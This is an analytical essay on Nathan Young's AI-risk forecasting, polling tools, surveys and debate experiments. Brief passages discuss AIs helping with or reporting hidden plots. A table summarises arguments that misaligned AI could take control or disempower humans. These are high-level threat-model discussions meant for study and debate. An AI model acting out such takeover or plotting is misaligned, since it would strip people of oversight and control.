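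An honest AI must also recognise a plot before it can report it, and a plotter could split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Even if the AI gives a warning, it is useless if nobody believes it in time. Young thought that plots involving software would be especially fragile, since code breaks easily and AIs had few large public projects to learn from. That argument has become less convincing, because Todd's figures on time horizons show that by April 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a person three hours about 80% of the time.

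Young proposed training AIs to report suspicious activity to people or to one another. A commenter called this genius, and Young replied that somebody else had suggested it to him. It seems a good idea, particularly if companies train their models in different ways, so that one mistake doesn't stop all of them from reporting.

### From 5% to 1%

In the same 2023 post, Young criticised the habit of arguing over P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and called himself one of the worst offenders. He thought people were fighting over a made-up number when they could be comparing forecasts for the next three years or so, beyond which he considered forecasts terrible. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes a similar complaint, mocking the number as something people invent when there are too many considerations to keep in mind.

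Todd's experience supports Young here. Todd's early forecasts were too slow, but by the end of 2025 he had worked out why, and his later ones were more accurate. Nobody can correct forecasts of extinction this way. But a three-year forecast can't replace a long-run estimate for someone deciding whether to support a pause, because the main reason for pausing may be a danger more than three years away.

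Young kept giving an estimate anyway. In April 2024, the notes for *#8 Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, described him as a "tentative AI optimist" with a P(doom) of 2–9%. In September 2025 he wrote that his estimate had fallen from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He called this a matter of vibes and warned that he might be very wrong. He had spent about 30 minutes on the post.

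He listed 11 considerations. Five pointed to less risk, three to more, and he was unsure about the rest. He separated dangers that any civilisation like ours would face from those that depend on recent choices, and thought the second kind much less important. Yet four of his five reassuring points were of the second kind: AGI timelines were getting longer, revenue was spreading across many companies, this spread would make huge data centres harder to justify, and the public was turning against AI. The fifth was that people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. A commenter on the EA Forum copy couldn't see how all this added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. It is hard to see, because a fivefold drop requires strong evidence and most of Young's was of the kind he considered less important.

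Some of that evidence has also weakened. Timelines were getting longer when he wrote, but they have since shortened sharply. He doubted growth could continue given the cost of chips and energy, though he admitted he hadn't done the sums. AI revenue has since beaten most forecasts, which makes the spending easier to justify.

Readers of *My AI Vibes are Shifting* on LessWrong objected most to what Young had left out. One said he had barely discussed the biggest question, which was how hard it is to control systems much smarter than people. Young expected governments to tax the many AI companies and stop any one of them from taking over. He asked why SpaceX doesn't run a country. A commenter answered that rockets and money can't replace workers and governments, but AGI might do the work of both. Young replied that AI companies would still depend on outside suppliers, contractors and land that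 governments control.

That dependence could give people more time, but it doesn't explain why governments would stay in charge as it shrank. Another commenter noted that it is harder to stop 30 racing companies from releasing a dangerous AI than to stop three, since a single failure could be enough. Many AIs may help to expose a plot, as Young argued in 2023, but more developers also create more chances for something to go wrong. Elsewhere, Young comes closer to his critics' question by comparing the competence people need to build AGI with the competence they need to align it. The problem is fairly easy if building AGI takes at least as much competence as aligning it, but if alignment takes much more, a civilisation could build AGI that it can't control.

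### Whether to slow down

Young's support for slowing AI has been cautious and partly tactical. In 2023, he gave $100 to Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist organising a public campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, because he thought her work could give cover for slowing down. AI companies were cooperating at the time, but he wanted some pushback ready if they stopped, because a negotiator needs an alternative in case talks fail.

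Elmore wanted the moratorium itself. In her Manifund proposal she asked for $85,000 to spend six months building a movement that would make AI companies show their products were safe before going ahead. She also thought that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable, which is close to Young's reasoning. She took seriously the objection that if a pause stopped companies from using more computing power but not from improving their algorithms, AI could jump ahead when the pause ended. She still thought a pause was the best option, because she didn't expect researchers to solve alignment without more time.

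Young suggested requiring human involvement in transactions above a certain size, to stop AIs from easily gaining control of large resources. He thought the right number of AI companies depended on how quickly AI would improve, with perhaps only one if progress was very rapid and many at a similar level if it was gradual. He also saw a drawback in slowing AI, because it would delay an end to aging, and he hoped to find ways to cut the risk while keeping the benefits.

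By September 2025 he still considered AI a very serious issue, but he wanted to understand it, not necessarily to slow it down in the next two years. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the same post. He found it credible that humanity gets only one attempt at AGI, and wrote that if the attempt lasted ten years, it would feel like a reason to stop building AI now. He then used combined AGI forecasts to estimate that it would last about six years from ChatGPT's launch, which he placed in about 2024. Counting from the actual launch in November 2022 gives more than seven years, which is still under ten. His two-year window runs until September 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive that year.

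## Polls and surveys that map where people disagree

Building a probability tree takes hours, and most people won't do it, but answering a poll takes much less effort. Young's main polling tool is Viewpoints, the website Buterin paid for. Someone starts a poll with a list of short statements, and visitors answer each one with "agree", "disagree", "it's complicated" or "skip". They can also add statements for later visitors to vote on. The votes are anonymous, but voters can see how much other people agree with them.

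### How opinion clustering works

In his Manifund proposal, Young described Viewpoints as similar to Polis, but easier to use and easier for him to extend. Polis is an older open-source tool that Taiwan's government has used to consult the public. It records people's votes on statements in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, scoring agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which people's answers vary most, and uses these as the axes of a map. People who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm groups people by their position on the map, and Polis lists the statements that each group supports much more than everyone else does.

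Viewpoints has the same statements and voting. A user praised its "clustering view", so it seems to group voters too, but Young doesn't explain in his proposal how Viewpoints calculates the groups.

Grouping can reveal things that overall percentages hide. Suppose twelve people vote on many statements about AI and fall into two groups of six. Three of the results are:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Overall |
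|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should pause AI training | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 50% |
| AI will cause mass unemployment | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Companies should publish safety tests | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 92% |

Only the pause statement separates the two groups. If each member of one group is paired with each member of the other, all 36 pairs disagree about a pause, while no two people in the same group do. On unemployment, half of the mixed pairs disagree, and so do 9 of the 15 pairs within each group. An ordinary poll would report the two statements as equally divisive. The statement on safety tests is useful because both groups could act on it together.

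No single statement can create the groups, so the pause becomes the main divide only if people's other answers correlate with their votes on it. If the twelve had voted only on a pause and unemployment, they would form four groups of three, and a program could just as well split them over unemployment as over the pause. The map therefore depends on which statements people submit. Ten rewordings of the pause statement would make that divide look more important than it is.

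### Polls of effective altruists

After FTX collapsed, Young used Polis itself to ask EA Forum users about EA, its governance and FTX in *Polis (Cluster) Poll* (2022). By the time one reader reviewed the results, 220 people had voted on 185 statements, and they fell into two clusters of about the same size. One cluster believed in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its members also thought that EA was modest about what it knew and that effective altruists shouldn't blame themselves for FTX, and they were unenthusiastic about making EA more democratic. The other cluster took the opposite positions.

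The same reader, commenting under *Polis (Cluster) Poll*, criticised the report that Polis produced. The report listed statements with 60% agreement as majority views, though Young had warned people not to use the poll to say what share of effective altruists believed something. Many of these statements were bland, such as one that FTX's leaders had made poor decisions. Another combined two claims, that EA was modest and that outsiders didn't think so, and a person who disagreed could have been rejecting either. The reader also couldn't understand the map. Most of these faults come from letting anyone write the statements, but doing so also brings in opinions the organiser hadn't thought of.

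Young had similar trouble with Viewpoints. In June 2023 he opened a poll on EA strategy, *EA Strategy Fortnight Surfacing Poll (89 responses so far)*, and then asked forum users about statements that had left many voters unsure. One was that grantmakers should not sit on the boards of organisations they fund. Somebody had told him that this was normal practice outside EA. Another was that the FTX crisis had affected outside impressions of EA "a lot", and he wanted to know what people meant by agreeing. A commenter complained that the site didn't give a full breakdown, so if 30% of voters agreed with someone, the other 70% might have disagreed or skipped the question.

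Young polled 59 people on EA norms after another forum user had listed things effective altruists shouldn't do, and published the full breakdown in *A list of things EAs should and shouldn't do*. He was looking for rules that at least 70% would accept. On whether people should avoid promoting illegal drugs to colleagues, 41% agreed, 20% disagreed and 35% said it was complicated. A narrower rule, about colleagues who report to you, made his final list. The "it's complicated" button is useful here because a high count suggests that a statement needs rewriting. On employer-provided housing, 27% wanted to limit it to very short periods and 37% didn't, so he left that rule out. One commenter pointed out that the case for adopting a norm depends on its likely effects as well as on how many people agree with it.

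Users mostly liked Viewpoints. Luke Freeman, who ran the charity Giving What We Can, said it gave a more detailed picture of opinion than upvotes and comments. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, thanked Young for using it to help people have a good conversation about a heated topic. But Saul Munn thought filling in a poll felt like completing a census form and became repetitive after two or three minutes, and he asked for keyboard controls and more game-like features. Boredom also affects the results, because people who get bored leave gaps in the table of votes. Young was "pretty uncertain" whether the tool was deeply useful.

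Young's best-documented polls of this kind are about EA, but researchers have also mapped disagreement about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, whose views fell into two clusters. It also tested how different arguments for AI safety changed their minds, a question Young had already put to the public.

### Ten arguments for AI risk

In August 2024 Young and Katja Grace published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the wiki of AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys. They broke each argument into short steps so that readers could find the step they rejected, and listed selected counterarguments below the argument. For most of the arguments they also named well-known people who had discussed them favourably. Young gave each of those people an 80% chance of having endorsed the argument at the time.

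| Argument | Reasoning in brief | A counterargument they list |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build capable AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare, and the AIs take control | AI may not tend to have harmful goals |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, so superior AI will dominate humans | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but don't dominate them |
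| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it | Software far better than people hasn't disempowered its users |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also help people to act faster |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people impose a future that others would find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that gives people power |
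| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI works inside, so it is more likely to do harm | People have long used biological products they didn't understand |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can leave everyone worse off | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
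| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which tend to bring large risks | Electricity has large effects too |
| Expert opinion | Median experts often put 0.4% to 5% on extinction or similar | Nobody has shown skill at forecasting such events |

Several of the ten arguments describe the same route to disaster in different terms, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence, even for a reader who finds them all fairly convincing.

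LessWrong readers voted on whether each argument was compelling, and the argument from expert opinion came last. This surprised one commenter, who thought the argument was obviously good. Others replied that AI experts had mostly dismissed AGI in the past and that their forecasts depended heavily on wording. Another reader said that experts' beliefs aren't what makes AI dangerous, and that the reasons that persuaded the experts would be more useful. These are sensible objections from people who already know the subject, but someone new to it has more reason to care what experts think.

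Another commenter thought the counterarguments were weak and suggested better ones. One was that language models already understand human motives well because they learn from human writing, so getting an AI to grasp what people want is less of a problem than it once seemed. That doesn't settle whether an AI would care what people want. One voter was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why, and told the authors they had more arguments to find.

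Readers also criticised the voting, because "compelling" doesn't measure how much an argument should change someone's mind. Percentage points don't measure this well either, because an argument that doubles the odds of catastrophe moves a person from 50% to 67%, but a person at 1% only to about 2%. One reader suggested asking what probability of catastrophe each argument would justify on its own, from 0.01% up to 90%.

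### The survey of 500 Americans

While writing the list, Grace and Young wondered whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the survey a "small and scrappy poll" and reports the results without careful analysis.

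Each participant first gave a probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause people to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". The participant then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. There were eleven arguments, including a control that the authors added. They introduced the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

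In the main round, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If the arguments did nothing and people changed their answers at random, a gap at least that large between the number raising and lowering their estimates would appear about 7% of the time. The average estimate started at 24%, with a median of 11%, and rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points), which is a very small effect.

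The arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed, all about familiar human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, and expert opinion came last. But if each argument went to an equal number of people, only about 45 saw each one. On average, nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so a few different answers could change the ranking.

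The control argument's results are another reason for caution. It was third worst at raising estimates but third best on compellingness, where every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell good arguments from noise. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* was more charitable, suggesting that AI really will contribute to music and that people may have rated the argument as a good one for that claim. Other answers are harder to explain, such as that of a participant who gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

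There is also a simple explanation for why the argument from expert opinion came last on the authors' measure. The argument mentioned a figure of about 5%, and more than half of the participants had started above that, so they should have lowered their estimates if they believed the experts. The argument may therefore have worked quite well.

People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often than people who chose from buttons, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice on a slider. The button users also gave much lower initial estimates. Young suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

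In the first round, the authors printed counterarguments under each argument, as on the wiki. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change them. Chance alone would rarely produce a split that uneven. When the authors removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Forty people is a small sample, and the authors didn't compare the two versions within one round. But if the effect is real, the wiki's balanced layout makes readers less worried about AI, even when they say the argument was fairly compelling. One commenter suggested printing a reply to each counterargument, though that might reverse the effect again.

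### Who chooses to answer

Grace and Young's starting estimates, a median of 11% and an average of 24%, are close to those from a more careful survey. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* estimates that the median US adult gives a 15% chance of extinction from AI this century, with an average of 26%. The similarity doesn't show that Grace and Young's sample was representative. Their question should have produced higher numbers, because it assumed that very advanced AI would exist and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, but the buttons may have lowered the answers.

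It is also unclear how seriously people mean these numbers. The most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey was around 1%, and 68% of adults would say they worry at most a little in daily life about AI's possible harms. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey similarly argued that the world would look different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and weighted their answers so that the sample matched the population. Young can't do this with polls on X or the EA Forum, where people choose whether to answer. Suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 users want to pause AI, and half of them answer a poll about it. If a tenth of the other 800 answer, the poll gets 100 votes for a pause and 80 against, and shows 56% support when the true figure is 20%. The error would be the same on a forum ten times the size.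 Polls of Young's followers on X have a further problem, because these people chose to follow someone who writes about AI and forecasting.

When a reader asked whether his 59 voters on EA norms were representative, Young guessed "3-6/10". He has also argued, in the comments on his Polis poll, that respondents don't have to be representative because this kind of polling is about the breadth of opinions and how they correlate. He is right about breadth. If 30 volunteers hold a view, the view exists, and a poll can find it easily. Correlations are less reliable, because if people with mild or mixed opinions don't vote, the remaining voters will form two neat camps that may not exist in the wider community. The equal size of the two FTX clusters is also not evidence of how many effective altruists belong to each.

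Researchers can reduce self-selection, but it takes work. In an October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts explained how Grace's team surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, hid the topic in the invitation, paid people to take part and sent many reminders. Hiding the topic helps most, because people can't avoid a survey about extinction if they don't know what it's about. Even with these measures, only 15% responded.

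### Mapping a debate without a poll

Young has also tried to map opinion without asking anyone to vote. *A new process for mapping discussions* (2024) describes his site FindingConsensus.AI, which charted how public figures and organisations would answer specific questions about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. When they had not answered a question directly, his team guessed from their statements. The venture capital firm a16z had said the bill would damage the AI ecosystem, so the team charted the firm as almost certain that the bill would hamstring the industry.

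The charts helped separate disagreements that people had been arguing about all at once. Whether the bill would affect more than ten companies within five years sounds like a factual question, but some people were confident that it would and others that it wouldn't. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thought it almost certainly would, partly because the bill's reach depended on the cost of training a model, and nobody knew how officials would calculate that cost. That is a much narrower dispute than whether the bill is good, and better drafting could settle it. Young, who mildly supported the bill, said the work had made it easier for him to sympathise with some of its opponents.

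In one essay, Young compared public debate to the film *50 First Dates*, in which a man has to win over a woman who forgets him every night. He wanted debates to have checkpoints, as video games do, where people record what they agree on and start from there next time. He thought the bill SB 1047 had partly worked this way, because it had been rewritten several times to meet objections while keeping most of what supporters liked. The governor vetoed it anyway, the day before the essay appeared on the EA Forum.

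Guessing people's opinions was the most contentious part. One commenter wanted public figures to be able to opt out, and Young asked whether they should also be able to opt out of newspaper articles. But newspapers normally quote people, whereas a guess plotted on a chart looks like an answer the person gave. Young did label the positions as estimates and let people correct quotes about them. A LessWrong reader said the charts only confirmed what he already knew about who was on which side, and that the sample was too small and unrepresentative to change his mind. Young admitted that the site wasn't clearly valuable yet, though one journalist had called this kind of site useful.

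*Debate experiments*, which Young published in June 2025, describes his attempts to improve live arguments. He had moderated two debates at The Curve, an AI conference. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, debated the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and Ball debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. Young thought debaters who worry about their status won't admit mistakes, so he tried to give each speaker blocks of time to control the discussion. He judged the results "okay but not great". Both debates took a long time to reach the real disagreement, and he recalled Ball and Weil saying beforehand that they didn't really understand each other's positions.

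He had more success with a session on American politics in which one respected questioner decided what to ask and could ignore everyone else. He now thinks a well-informed investigator matters most. He may also ask debaters to talk beforehand and work out exactly where they differ. Voting on a short list of statements could help them do this.
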